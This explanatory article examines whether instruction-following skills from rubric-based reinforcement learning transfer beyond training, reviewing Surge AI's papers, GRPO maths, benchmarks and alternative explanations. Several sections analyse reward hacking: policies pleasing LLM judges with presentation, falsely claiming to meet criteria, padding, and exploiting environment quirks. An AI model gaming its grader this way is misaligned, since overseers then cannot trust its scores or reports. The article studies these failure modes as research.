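# Transfer of instruction-following skills learned from rubric-based training

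## Rubric training and what counts as transfer

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, someone writes a rubric for each training task, listing the criteria a good response must satisfy. The language model being trained attempts the task several times, a second language model grades each attempt on each criterion, and a training algorithm makes the first model more likely to produce responses like its better attempts. The method suits tasks with no answer key, such as writing a business letter, planning a week's schedule or replying to an angry customer.

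Rubric training can raise a model's scores on the tasks it trains on, but it is harder to establish what the model has learned. In 2026, researchers at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, claimed that rubric training teaches general abilities that are useful well outside the training tasks and settings. The competing explanation is that much of the gain comes from habits that raise scores only under conditions like those in training.

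### From a checklist to a change in the model

The limits of two older methods explain the interest in rubrics. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model trained on their choices gives each new response a single score. It is hard to tell why a response scored high or low, which Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, count among the main reasons for turning to rubrics. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer against a known result or runs tests on code. This works for arithmetic but not for tasks like writing a letter. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point out that a checkable answer amounts to a rubric with one criterion, so rubric training extends the same method to tasks with many requirements and no single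 right answer.

A prompt might ask for a notice to tenants about a day without water. Its rubric might have ten criteria, such as giving the date, giving the hours, staying under 120 words, and naming a person to call. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes several responses to the prompt, called rollouts. Gunjal and colleagues drew sixteen rollouts per prompt, as did Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, the first of the two Surge AI papers discussed here. A judge, usually another language model, then reads each rollout and answers yes or no for every criterion.

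The plainest reward is the share of yeses. With *m* criteria, and *v* equal to 1 where the response satisfies the criterion and 0 where it does not, *RubricArmor* (2026) gives it as

$$r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i$$

Some criteria matter more than others, and Gunjal and colleagues allow for that with weights:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

They label each criterion essential, important, optional or pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They word pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so a good response satisfies them. On a rubric with one criterion of each kind, a response that misses only the essential one earns 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66, while a response that misses only the optional one earns about 0.90. Without weights, both would earn 0.75. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and having it weigh the criteria itself in one overall rating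 from 1 to 10.

The second Surge AI paper, *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), also allows for bonus criteria, which can only raise the reward, and penalty criteria, which can only lower it. In its instruction-following run, though, every criterion was a required one, so the reward was again the share of criteria met. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judged the responses during training. The rubric writers had tested it beforehand by editing a response so that the correct verdict on a criterion flipped, then checking that the judge's verdict flipped too. When one criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, the judge counted "his heart" as a violation, so the criterion had to define poetic alliteration.

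The rewards then have to become a change in the policy. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each rollout only with the others from the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, and the result is the rollout's advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

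If four rollouts of the tenants' notice satisfy five, six, seven and eight of the ten criteria, the mean reward is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.112.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.15 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.7 | +0.05 | +0.45 |
| D | 0.8 | +0.15 | +1.34 |

This uses the standard deviation formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which averages the squared deviations over all rollouts. Dividing their sum by three instead of four would give ±1.16 and ±0.39, with the same ranking. The update pushes up the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in rollouts C and D and pushes it down in A and B, most strongly for D and A. A cap on how much a change in any token's probability can count and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model both limit the step.

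If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, which is why Mehta and colleagues put effort into tasks on which models succeed some of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in reward. If four rollouts satisfy 25, 26, 27 and 28 of a rubric's forty criteria, they get exactly the advantages in the table, even though one misjudged criterion could erase the difference between neighbours. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias towards prompts with little variation in reward, along with a proposal to drop the division. However, dropping it gives less weight to questions that the model rarely gets right.

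The arithmetic also discards most of the rubric's detail. A notice that omits the date and one that exceeds the word limit both score 0.9, so GRPO treats them alike. Dense rubrics give a person who reads the marks the detailed feedback that Mehta and colleagues describe, showing which aspects of a task went well. But the policy update uses only one number per rollout, so any connection between that number and a particular criterion has to emerge over many rollouts.

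### Two ways of counting success

Papers on rubric training report two scores that are easy to confuse. The criterion pass rate is the share of criteria that a response satisfies, averaged over tasks. The task pass rate is the share of tasks on which the response satisfies every criterion.

Suppose a task has 20 criteria and the model has a 95% chance of satisfying each one, independently of the rest. Its chance of passing the whole task is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Raising the chance per criterion by three points, to 98%, raises the chance of passing the whole task by about 31 points, to about 67%.

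In practice, failures on different criteria are correlated, because a response that misreads the prompt will fail several at once. For a given criterion pass rate, this clustering leaves more tasks with no failures. In the extreme case, a model that satisfies every criterion on 95 of 100 tasks and none on the other five has criterion and task pass rates of 95%.

A small run in *Autorubric* (2026) has numbers of both kinds. Rao and Callison-Burch took 402 prompts with about seven criteria each, kept a fifth of them for validation and trained a model of 4 billion parameters on the rest. The mean score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third. On the validation prompts, the responses that satisfied every criterion went from 21 to 30 out of 81. One can report that run as a gain of five points or as a gain of 43%, and both are accurate. (Nine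 responses out of 81 is also not very many.)

The ComplexConstraints results have the same problem. Mehta and colleagues report a gain of 15.5 points in criterion pass rate on their own held-out prompts, and gains of 8.4 and 10.1 points in task pass rate on two outside benchmarks. Because the units differ, dividing the outside gains by the held-out gain does not show that somewhat more than half of the improvement carried over.

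### The claim, and who makes it

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (June 2026), Mehta and colleagues conclude that the constraint tracking, workflow decomposition and quality standards their models learned in training are "general competencies, not environment-specific heuristics". They base this on two experiments. In one, the researchers trained a small model on about 900 single prompts, each containing many requirements. In the other, they trained a much larger model in CoreCraft, a simulated customer-support operation at an online shop for computer parts. Both models improved on outside tests.

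Constraint tracking means keeping many requirements in force at once, as a person does when cooking for six with one guest allergic to nuts, another who eats no meat, and an oven in use until seven. Workflow decomposition means breaking a job into steps and taking them in an order that works. For example, a person renewing a passport gets the photograph before sending off the form. Quality standards are the requirements that good work meets even if nobody has asked for each one. A good note to a landlord, for instance, explains what broke, when it broke and what the tenant wants done.

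An environment here means everything the model trains with: tasks, tools, data and grader. A general skill improves results wherever a task calls for it. An environment-specific heuristic is a learned habit that earns reward only where features of the training environment recur. The line between them is not always sharp, because a habit can carry over to some new settings and fail in others.

Mehta and colleagues made an earlier form of this claim in the CoreCraft paper in February 2026. They began with the hypothesis that realistic environments teach general skills. They compared transcripts of their model on identical tasks before and after training, and concluded that it had learned transferable skills in task decomposition, constraint handling and response structuring. After training, for instance, the model kept to a 30-day window when it searched for a customer's orders. They describe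 examples of each skill but give no counts.

The February paper attributes transfer to the quality, diversity and realism of the environment, and treats expert-written rubrics as one of several merits. The June paper gives the rubrics the central role, using the same CoreCraft run as part of its evidence. Neither paper varies the rubrics while holding everything else fixed, and both leave controlled comparisons to future work. The June paper is more cautious in its results section than in its discussion. In the results, it presents a shared skill of tracking requirements as a hypothesis, and cautions that the instruction-following figures come from a single training run, with no estimate of how much results vary between runs.

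Surge AI has a commercial interest in whether gains from rubric training transfer. Both papers list it as their authors' affiliation, and one of those authors, Edwin Chen, founded it. The company took in more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Surge AI Reportedly Targeting $1 Billion in First-Ever Fundraise*, which relays reporting by Reuters. Its sales page, *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, offers prompts and rubrics for "Complex Instruction Following" as well as training environments for office work and tool use. Some laboratories can train on a full dataset first and pay only if their metrics improve. A laboratory that buys such data wants gains on its own tasks, so a finding that the gains transfer bears directly on what the data is worth.

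These concerns don't make the numbers wrong, but they are a reason to want someone else to repeat the experiment. That is difficult at present because the authors have published the 75 prompts in their benchmark but don't mention the 1,000 training prompts in their data statement. Gunjal and colleagues wrote *Rubrics as Rewards* at Scale AI, which, like Surge AI, sells training data.

### What can change between training and test

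Transfer is improvement on something the model did not train on. An evaluation can differ from the training in at least seven ways. A random held-out split, which consists of tasks from the same source that the researchers set aside before training, differs in very few of them.

| What changes | Example | In a random held-out split |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The same kind of request about other people and dates | Changes |
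| Constraint types | Length limits in training, "only if the customer asks" rules in the test | Same mix |
| Task form | One long prompt in training, a conversation in the test | Same |
| Answer form | A written explanation in training, a multiple-choice letter in the test | Same |
| Subject | Customer support in training, grading coursework in the test | Same mix |
| Tools | A shop's order database in training, a calendar and a spreadsheet in the test | Same |
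| Grader | Another judge, other rubric writers or a program that checks the result | Normally the same |

Format transfer is improvement when the form of the task or answer is new, and domain transfer is improvement when the subject or kind of work is new. Authors often call either one "out-of-distribution", and the new tasks can still be close to the training tasks. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues trained their model on questions related to two sets of mathematics problems, with step-by-step reasoning, and counted every other benchmark as out of domain. Those benchmarks were all still mathematics, including Chinese mathematics tests and, if the definition is read literally, the same two problem sets when the model could use tools.

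Mehta and colleagues randomly split the CoreCraft tasks into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing. The ComplexConstraints split was 90/10. A random split makes the two parts alike in everything except the particular tasks. A gain on the held-out part is therefore evidence against the model having memorised its training prompts, but not against any explanation that relies on what the two parts share.

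Suppose the judge tended to give credit to responses that open by restating every requirement, whether or not they go on to meet them. A policy in training would learn to open its responses that way. Its held-out score would rise, just as it would if the policy had become better at tracking constraints, because the same judge would be scoring the same kind of response. The gain would therefore be consistent with either explanation. The public ComplexConstraints benchmark of 75 prompts has the same problem, since the same pipeline of experts produced it.

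External benchmarks, built separately from the training data, differ from training in more ways, but rarely in every way. Mehta and colleagues used two for instruction following, AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge. Both include conversations, which the training prompts did not, but both still use a language model to grade responses against rubrics. AdvancedIF may also not be entirely separate. Mehta and colleagues describe it as Meta's benchmark, independently designed, with different rubric authors, but Sacra, a market-research firm, lists it among the benchmarks that Surge AI developed in partnership with Meta. If Sacra is right, the company that supplied the training rubrics also helped develop the test.

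Other tests change a different part of the set-up. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch trained with a Google model as judge, then had an OpenAI model grade fresh responses from before and after training, which changed little besides the grader. Gunjal and colleagues rewarded written answers to science questions, then tested the model on multiple choice. This changed the answer format and the marking method but not the subject, because they had chosen training questions to match the test's categories.

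The move from CoreCraft to Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tool-use tasks, is a much bigger change. The model goes from 23 tools in one simulated company to 604 tools across 32 applications, with new subjects and a different grading method. A gain that persists through all these changes is hard to attribute to a quirk of the original judge or to familiarity with particular tools. But if the gain is smaller on Toolathlon, the score alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

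## Why rubric-trained skills might carry over, and why they might not

Surge AI's researchers explain the gains on outside tests by arguing that a model can't do well on dense rubrics without getting better at handling requirements in general. Their argument has gaps, and at least five other explanations fit some of the same results.

### The argument for generality

Many instruction-following tests draw on a small, fixed set of rules about form, such as staying under 300 words or using no commas. A model can learn a reflex for each rule, as Surge AI points out in its blog post on ComplexConstraints. When a prompt contains "no commas", the model leaves them out, whatever the text is about.

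The ComplexConstraints prompts contain rules that depend on the situation, such as a rule against assigning anyone with a religious dietary restriction to pork prep. To follow it, the model has to find out who works there, infer what each restriction implies and check the assignments. Moving one person may then leave another station short-staffed. A learned response to the word "pork" would help little in the next prompt, which has different people and rules. Surge AI concludes that a model can succeed only by tracking many interdependent requirements at once, and that this ability helps on any test that calls for it.

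The weak point in this argument is the word "succeed", because the reward is the share of criteria met, and a policy can earn more without solving the entangled part of a task. It might get a date format, a heading and a word limit right that it used to miss, and still assign pork to the wrong person. The small model that Mehta and colleagues trained went from meeting 57.9% of criteria to 73.4%, a gain that could come from simple fixes like these or from solving the entangled parts. The rubric writers labelled every criterion as explicit or implicit and as objective or subjective. A breakdown of the gain by label would help show which kind of improvement occurred, but the paper gives only the total.

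Mehta and colleagues also argue that marks on separate criteria let training target several competencies independently. With one number per rollout, GRPO can do this only statistically. A habit spreads if the responses that contain it tend to score above their group's mean, which favours habits that help with many criteria. Suppose every rubric has 20 criteria and a tenth of the prompts have a word limit. A habit that raises the chance of meeting word limits by 50 percentage points adds 0.5 × 1/20 × 1/10, or 0.0025, to the average reward. Rereading the prompt before answering might raise the chance of meeting each criterion by only 1 percentage point, but that would add 0.01, four times as much.

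This is probably the best reason to expect varied, dense rubrics to teach general skills. However, the gains add up in the same way for any habit that raises the score on every criterion a little, including a confident tone that makes the judge slightly more likely to answer yes.

The last step is transfer between formats. Mehta and colleagues hypothesise that tracking many requirements is one skill, whether the requirements come in a dense prompt, in a system prompt (standing instructions that apply to a whole conversation) or over many turns. In all three cases the model has to keep following earlier requirements while it writes. Unlike a single prompt, a conversation also requires the model to find instructions from many turns ago and decide whether a later message cancels them. Laban and colleagues found that performance dropped by 39% on average when single-prompt tasks became underspecified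 conversations. Mehta and colleagues cite this as a sign of how much room for improvement remains, but it also suggests that models can handle requirements in one prompt and still lose them in a conversation. If so, the two formats share at most part of the skill.

### Constraints, workflows and quality standards

The claim groups constraint tracking, workflow decomposition and quality standards together, but one could transfer without the others.

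ComplexConstraints most directly trains constraint tracking. Keeping track of a requirement could work in any subject, but recognising a violation often takes knowledge of the subject. For example, a model can keep track of a request for a gluten-free recipe and still include soy sauce if it hasn't learned that most soy sauce contains wheat. The training will therefore probably transfer better to requirements that the prompt spells out than to those that depend on unfamiliar facts.

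The evidence for workflow decomposition comes mainly from CoreCraft, where the model works through many steps with tools. Mehta and colleagues describe a task in which the trained model retrieved a customer's order and the catalogue, found that the computer case didn't fit the motherboard, recommended another case and then computed the new total. Checking for problems and fixing them before adding up the price is good practice in many jobs, but knowing to compare the case with the motherboard is useful only with computers.

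The CoreCraft judge graded only the final response, so training rewarded a good sequence of steps only through its result. Rewarding the result can be enough to reinforce the steps. *Composition-RL* (2026) argues that when the second of two mathematics problems depends on the answer to the first, a reward for the final answer implicitly rewards getting the intermediate one right. But a model that reaches the right result by a wasteful route earns the same reward as one that plans well.

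Quality standards vary most in how broadly they could transfer. After training, the CoreCraft model's emails about shipments gave the order reference, the carrier and status, a delivery window, next steps and contact details. Most of these details are specific to shops. Serving the purpose behind a request is a more general standard. In Surge AI's example, a user asks for the last three characters of each filename to get the file extensions, but this method fails for .jpeg and .c. A rubric can reward a response that splits the name at the final dot instead.

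Quality standards also depend most on the judge's taste, and many tool-use tests don't measure them. For example, a program that checks whether the model called the right function doesn't check whether its email was courteous. A gain on such a test may support the claim about workflows or constraints, but it isn't evidence for or against the claim about quality.

### What partial credit explains

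Mehta and colleagues list dense reward among the properties that explain transfer. Its effect on the speed of learning is easy to calculate. Suppose a rollout meets every criterion 1% of the time, and only a full pass earns any reward. GRPO learns from a group of 16 rollouts only if the group contains both a pass and a failure. The chance of that is

$$1 - 0.99^{16} - 0.01^{16} \approx 0.15$$

In the other 85% of groups, nearly always because every rollout failed, all the advantages are zero.

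Now suppose the same task has 20 criteria and rewards the share met. If the rollouts meet each criterion about 79% of the time, independently, they still meet all 20 about 1% of the time. But the number of criteria met has a standard deviation of about 1.8, and the chance that all 16 rollouts tie is less than one in a billion. Real failures cluster, so ties are more common, but partial credit will still usually give some rollouts higher rewards than others.

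How much this matters depends on the pass rate. If each rollout has a 5% chance of passing, 56% of groups contain both a pass and a failure. At 25%, 99% do. The CoreCraft model passed about 25% of the held-out tasks before training, but that average doesn't show how its passes were spread across tasks. If every task was equally hard for it, all-or-nothing reward would have separated the rollouts nearly as often as partial credit. If it always passed a quarter of the tasks and never passed the rest, all-or-nothing reward would have given it no training signal.

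Surge AI measured the effect of partial credit in another project, where it trained the 122-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on office tasks with many tools. The model earned some reward within four attempts on 16.8% of training tasks with all-or-nothing reward, and on 82.7% with partial credit. Not all of the tasks that earned partial credit were useful for learning, since four attempts that each meet eight of ten criteria get the same score and leave no difference to learn from. The graders were programs, so the benefit of partial credit doesn't depend on a language model judge.

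Partial credit doesn't determine what the policy learns. Suppose one rollout scores higher than another because it followed a phrase from the shop's returns policy that appears only in CoreCraft. GRPO reinforces that rollout just as it would if the higher score came from more careful planning. Mehta and colleagues warn that partial credit in a badly designed rubric can reward confidently wrong answers. Faster learning leads to transfer only if a general skill is the easiest way to raise the score, and counting more criteria doesn't ensure that.

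### Other explanations for the same gains

Surge AI warns in its post on office tasks that a policy can exploit any consistent feature of its training environment, including the tools, the grader and the task templates. For instance, the search tool in CoreCraft returns at most ten orders and gives no warning when there are more. A policy could learn to search again whenever exactly ten come back. That habit would earn reward in CoreCraft and help with other tools that have the same quirk, but it wouldn't help elsewhere. Such habits can therefore also raise scores on some outside tests. One of the outside tests for the CoreCraft model, τ²-Bench Retail, simulates customer service at a shop, as CoreCraft does.

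Rubric training may raise scores partly by teaching a model to write answers that please judges. Surge AI looked for responses that falsely claim to meet a criterion, and for padding aimed at judges that prefer long answers. It compared responses from before and after training and found no systematic loss of quality. This is evidence against gross failures, but part of the gain could still come from better presentation while quality stays level. Surge AI also used a separate model as the judge, not the one being trained. However, if the language models that grade AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge share the training judge's preferences, the same presentation will raise scores on those tests too. A later section covers measurements of this effect.

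Rubric-based training can reward longer or more thorough work, because an added sentence may satisfy another criterion and rarely causes the response to fail one, unless the rubric limits length. In tool use, being more thorough means taking more steps. The CoreCraft model went from 27.9 to 33.2 turns per task on Toolathlon, a 19% increase that Mehta and colleagues interpret as more deliberate problem-solving. They may be right, but a model that simply keeps working longer will also catch some of its own mistakes, without having become better at planning or tracking constraints. Thoroughness is useful and might transfer widely, but a developer might get some of it more cheaply by instructing the base model to double-check its work.

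**Elicitation of an existing ability.** On this account, the base model could already do what the tests require, and training made it do so more often. One of Surge AI's examples fits this explanation. A user mentions a love of sending flowers, and several turns later the conversation calls for a gift recommendation. Surge AI notes that both versions of the model tracked the detail, but the base model mentioned it only in its reasoning, while the trained model suggested a bouquet.

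The small amount of training data is another reason to doubt that rubric training taught new competencies. Mehta and colleagues used about 900 prompts, and they liken their result to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. In its original form, the hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later tuning mainly teaches it which style or format to use.

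Skills could transfer very broadly even if training only elicits existing abilities. In another post, Surge AI reports that training on documents, spreadsheets, web research and planning, with no coding tasks, also improved a model's scores on software-engineering benchmarks. This could happen because the model learned to carry long jobs through to the end, or because training made it apply coding abilities it already had.

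A test can resemble the training data because the same company recruited the writers or set the guidelines for both. In its post on ComplexConstraints, Surge AI confirms Sacra's report that it helped Meta build AdvancedIF. Different people may well have written the two sets of rubrics, but the rubrics could still share a house style in what counts as a criterion and how to word it. Surge AI's office-task collection is named "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon", after one of the benchmarks the company then used as an outside test. The tasks don't overlap, but the collection presumably resembles that benchmark more than it resembles an unrelated one.

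### What each explanation predicts

A gain should carry over to a new test as long as the test still contains whatever the gain depends on. Habits suited to one subject, such as a shop, stop helping when the subject changes, even if the judge stays the same. Habits that please the judge still work on a new subject but fail when a program checks the result. Longer responses help meet requirements about content but hurt when the new constraint is a strict word limit. The table applies this reasoning to each explanation, one change at a time.

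| Explanation | New format | New constraint types | New domain | Program or careful human as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New general skill | Gain lasts | Gain lasts | Gain lasts where the model knows the subject | Gain lasts |
| Habits fitted to the environment | Gain shrinks unless familiar cues remain | Little or no gain | Gain shrinks as tasks and tools become less similar | Gain mostly lasts on similar tasks |
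| Answers that please judges | Gain lasts with a similar judge | Gain lasts with a similar judge | Gain lasts with a similar judge | Gain mostly disappears |
| Longer or more thorough work | Gain lasts if there is room for more text or steps | Gain for content, loss for strict length limits | Gain lasts where extra checking helps | Gain lasts if the extra work fixes errors |
| Elicitation | Gain lasts | Gain lasts for types the base model can handle | Gain lasts where the base model has the ability | Gain lasts |
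| Shared authors or style | Gain lasts if the test shares the style | Gain lasts for types those authors favour | Gain lasts if the test shares the style | Gain lasts if the criteria stay the same |

The most common outside test uses a new set of prompts and another language model as judge. A general skill, elicitation, judge-pleasing and thoroughness would each explain a gain on it about equally well. A test written by unrelated authors and graded by a program would rule out judge-pleasing and make shared style an unlikely explanation. It would not rule out thoroughness, but researchers can check for that by comparing models at equal length or with equal numbers of steps. This comparison may somewhat understate a model's skill, because tracking constraints well may take a few extra steps. Each explanation could also account for part of the gain.

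Elicitation and a new general skill are especially hard to tell apart because their predictions are nearly the same in every column, so researchers have to test the base model. If the base model matches the trained one when given a better prompt or many more attempts, it probably had the ability already. A similar gain from much less informative training would also favour elicitation, and a later section describes experiments with rewards that had little to do with correctness.

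Whether rubric training mainly elicits existing abilities or teaches new ones matters a good deal for deciding what training data to buy, though it may not matter much to someone who only wants a model that follows instructions. If it mainly elicits existing abilities, cheaper data might do the same job, and the gains should be smaller for base models that already use those abilities well.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds skills

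Research on whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills has mostly used small, artificial tasks in which a program can check the answer exactly.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, make the strongest case that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. They first taught a model to predict what individual functions do to a string of characters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another. The model learned to solve combinations it hadn't seen, including some with more than two functions. Reinforcement learning on single functions improved the model's predictions for those functions but didn't teach it to combine them, according to an accompanying post.

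The ability to combine operations also carried over to a different task without any training on combinations there, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. This supports training on many requirements at once, but it also suggests that such training should help in a new domain only where the model can already handle each requirement separately.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, directly compared training on single operations with training on sequences of them. The operations acted on data structures, which are ways of storing data, such as lists and trees. For example, one copy of a model might practise inserting a number at a given position in a list, while another practised several operations in a row. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences. Training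 on sequences greatly improved performance on them and mostly kept or improved performance on single operations. Both copies trained for the same number of steps, but a sequence gives more practice per problem.

He and colleagues also prove a bound that helps to explain the difference. Let ε be the model's error rate on single operations as they occur in training. The chance of failing a task of *T* dependent steps is then at most

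$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T\,\epsilon$$

where $C_T$ measures how well the training covers the situations that arise during the longer task. With the best possible coverage, $C_T$ equals *T*, so a 2% error rate allows up to 20% failures over ten steps. Now suppose a situation arises once in every ten-step task but makes up only 1% of the training data. $C_T$ is then at least 100, the bound exceeds one, and good performance on single operations guarantees nothing.

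If a mistake on the first step always ruins the final answer, the error rate on that step can't exceed the failure rate on the whole task. Rubrics work similarly, because missing any criterion means failing the task. But this limit is weak for a model that still fails most tasks. The CoreCraft model failed about 63% of held-out tasks after training, so by this reasoning alone, it could miss a given criterion up to 63% of the time.

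Two other studies fit this pattern. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately nearly always failed problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* found that training on two-part problems helped with three-part problems and with standard tests. These results give some reason to expect that training on prompts with many constraints will help more than practicing one constraint at a time. But the sequence-trained model from He and colleagues improved only modestly on tasks that needed skills absent from its training, such as translating a story about clinic appointments into a formal problem.

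*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) gives more support to elicitation. The researchers used arithmetic problems in which arbitrary labels replace the numbers. Forward reasoning suits problems where the model must find the result of a series of operations, and backward reasoning suits those where it is given the result and must find the starting value. The researchers trained copies of a model on worked solutions that used only forward reasoning, only backward reasoning or a random mixture, then applied reinforcement learning on longer problems. The forward-only model improved only from 57.0% to 58.3%. The mixed model improved from 47.0% to 95.7%, mostly by learning which method to use on which problem, and the researchers saw no new method emerge.

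Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested composition, with less encouraging results than Yuan and colleagues. When the worked solutions included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning extended the ability to chains of three to five. Without those examples, it produced no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge this tension with the earlier work. Difficulty might explain part of the difference. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs of functions, whereas this model started with chains of at least three and was rewarded only for a correct final answer. If it almost never got one right, most groups of rollouts would have provided no learning signal, as in the 1% example above.

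*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) is consistent with that reading. In its experiments, reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training tasks were hard but within reach. For an ability to transfer to new surface contexts, the model also needed some exposure to those contexts in pretraining.

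That study measured pass@128, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. If a base model catches up with a trained one when both get many attempts, that suggests training only made existing solutions more frequent. Yuan and colleagues object that researchers often run this comparison on tasks the base model already does well. With enough attempts, the base model solves nearly every problem, so the comparison can't show whether the trained model has gained a new skill.

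These studies make it plausible that rubric training with many requirements improves a model's ability to combine them, at least when it can already handle each one. Whether that counts as a new skill depends on how much combining the base model had already learned. Mehta and colleagues started from models that had been trained extensively, probably on some prompts with several constraints, so even Krishnamurthy and colleagues' account would predict some improvement. All of these studies also used exact checks of the answer, so they show what reinforcement learning can teach when the reward is accurate, but not how much a model would still learn from a judge that sometimes rewards the wrong thing.

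## From single prompts to conversations and other instruction tests

Surge AI's evidence that constraint tracking is a general skill comes mainly from one training run. The model trained on single prompts, and most of the outside tests were conversations. It improved on both outside benchmarks, but the gains varied widely across their parts.

### The ComplexConstraints run

Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B (Thinking), a 4-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each training prompt was a single message with 10 to 40 criteria (median 19). Business writing made up 39% of the set and scheduling 22%. The rest included sorting data into categories, making personal plans and working with numbers.

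Surge AI gives expense claims as an example of a constraint with several steps. The model has to check the expense category, convert the currency at the right rate, apply the company's daily cap and put the result into a quarterly report. A wrong exchange rate can change whether the claim exceeds the cap, so one mistake may make the model fail several criteria.

Experts in each subject wrote each prompt, a reference response and then a rubric. A second expert reviewed the work, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. Before writing any criteria, the experts restated what the user wanted and why. In one example, a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary.

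The criterion pass rate rose from 57.9% to 73.4% on about 100 held-out prompts with some 2,000 criteria in total, so the gain is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of test prompts. Mehta and colleagues also point out that the trained model nearly matched Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, which is about sixty times its size and scored 73.9% without this training. That comparison favors the small model, because the large one answers without a separate reasoning stage and uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token.

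Mehta and colleagues did not use the outside benchmarks to tune the training or choose which model version to report, which makes the outside results more trustworthy. But without a control arm, they can't rule out that the same model would have gained some of those points from equally long training on simple formatting rules, or on the same prompts with cruder rubrics. Because they ran the training only once, they advise readers to rely more on the rough size of each gain than on its exact value.

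### What the outside tests measure

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meta's benchmark of 1,645 prompts. Of these, 402 are single messages with at least six instructions each. Another 736 are conversations in which something from an earlier turn still applies, which Meta calls carried context. The other 507 test whether the model obeys its system prompt (system steerability).

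One of the single messages asks for tips on losing weight. Its rubric has six criteria:

1. The response gives tips on how to lose weight.
2. It gives between five and ten tips.
3. The tips form a numbered list.
4. Each tip is one sentence long.
5. Every tip about food comes before every other tip.
6. Tip four is jumping rope.

The last two criteria interact. Jumping rope has nothing to do with food, so only the first three tips can be about food. OpenAI's o3-mini judges each criterion separately, and the response passes only if it meets all of them.

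Reasoning helps on this test, where Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 68.4% with normal thinking and 60.9% with minimal thinking. This is another reason not to conclude much from comparing the small Qwen model with the large one.

MultiChallenge consists entirely of conversations. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, collected 273 of them, each with up to ten turns, and the model under test writes only the last reply. The conversations fall into four groups, or axes:

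- **Instruction retention:** the user sets a rule in the first turn and says that it applies throughout. For example, someone planning a children's film festival rules out films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18.
- **Inference memory:** the last request depends on a detail the user mentioned earlier. A man says in passing that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes for her.
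- **Self-coherence:** the user contradicts something the model said earlier, and the model should not simply agree.
- **Reliable version editing:** the user revises a document several times and then refers back to an earlier version.

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues found that language models judged these conversations poorly. Models that read the whole conversation agreed with human raters only 37% of the time. The researchers therefore had people write one yes-or-no question for each conversation, such as whether any of the recipes contains nuts. Agreement rose to 94% when the judge was given this question and the final reply.

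MultiChallenge grades each conversation on only one requirement, even when the conversation contains many. It therefore tests whether a model retains a particular fact or rule, and only indirectly tests whether it can satisfy many requirements at once. AdvancedIF comes closer to testing for many requirements, because a response fails if it misses any criterion.

### Where the gains fell

Mehta and colleagues report these task pass rates:

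| Test | Items | Before training | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF: single messages | 402 | 34.1% | 40.1% | +6.0 |
| AdvancedIF: carried context | 736 | 28.8% | 35.9% | +7.1 |
| AdvancedIF: system steerability | 507 | 22.5% | 34.9% | +12.4 |
| **AdvancedIF overall** | 1,645 | 28.2% | 36.6% | +8.4 |
| MultiChallenge: instruction retention | 69 | 23.6% | 45.7% | +22.1 |
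| MultiChallenge: self-coherence | 50 | 33.5% | 44.0% | +10.5 |
| MultiChallenge: inference memory | 113 | 59.5% | 65.3% | +5.8 |
| **MultiChallenge overall** | 273 | 41.1% | 51.2% | +10.1 |

The gain on AdvancedIF was smallest for single messages, the format closest to the training prompts. Comparing it with the held-out gain takes a conversion, because one is in tasks and the other in criteria. Suppose that every single-message prompt has the average of 7.44 criteria and that the model meets each one independently. The criterion pass rates before and after training would then be

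$$0.341^{1/7.44} \approx 0.865 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.401^{1/7.44} \approx 0.884$$

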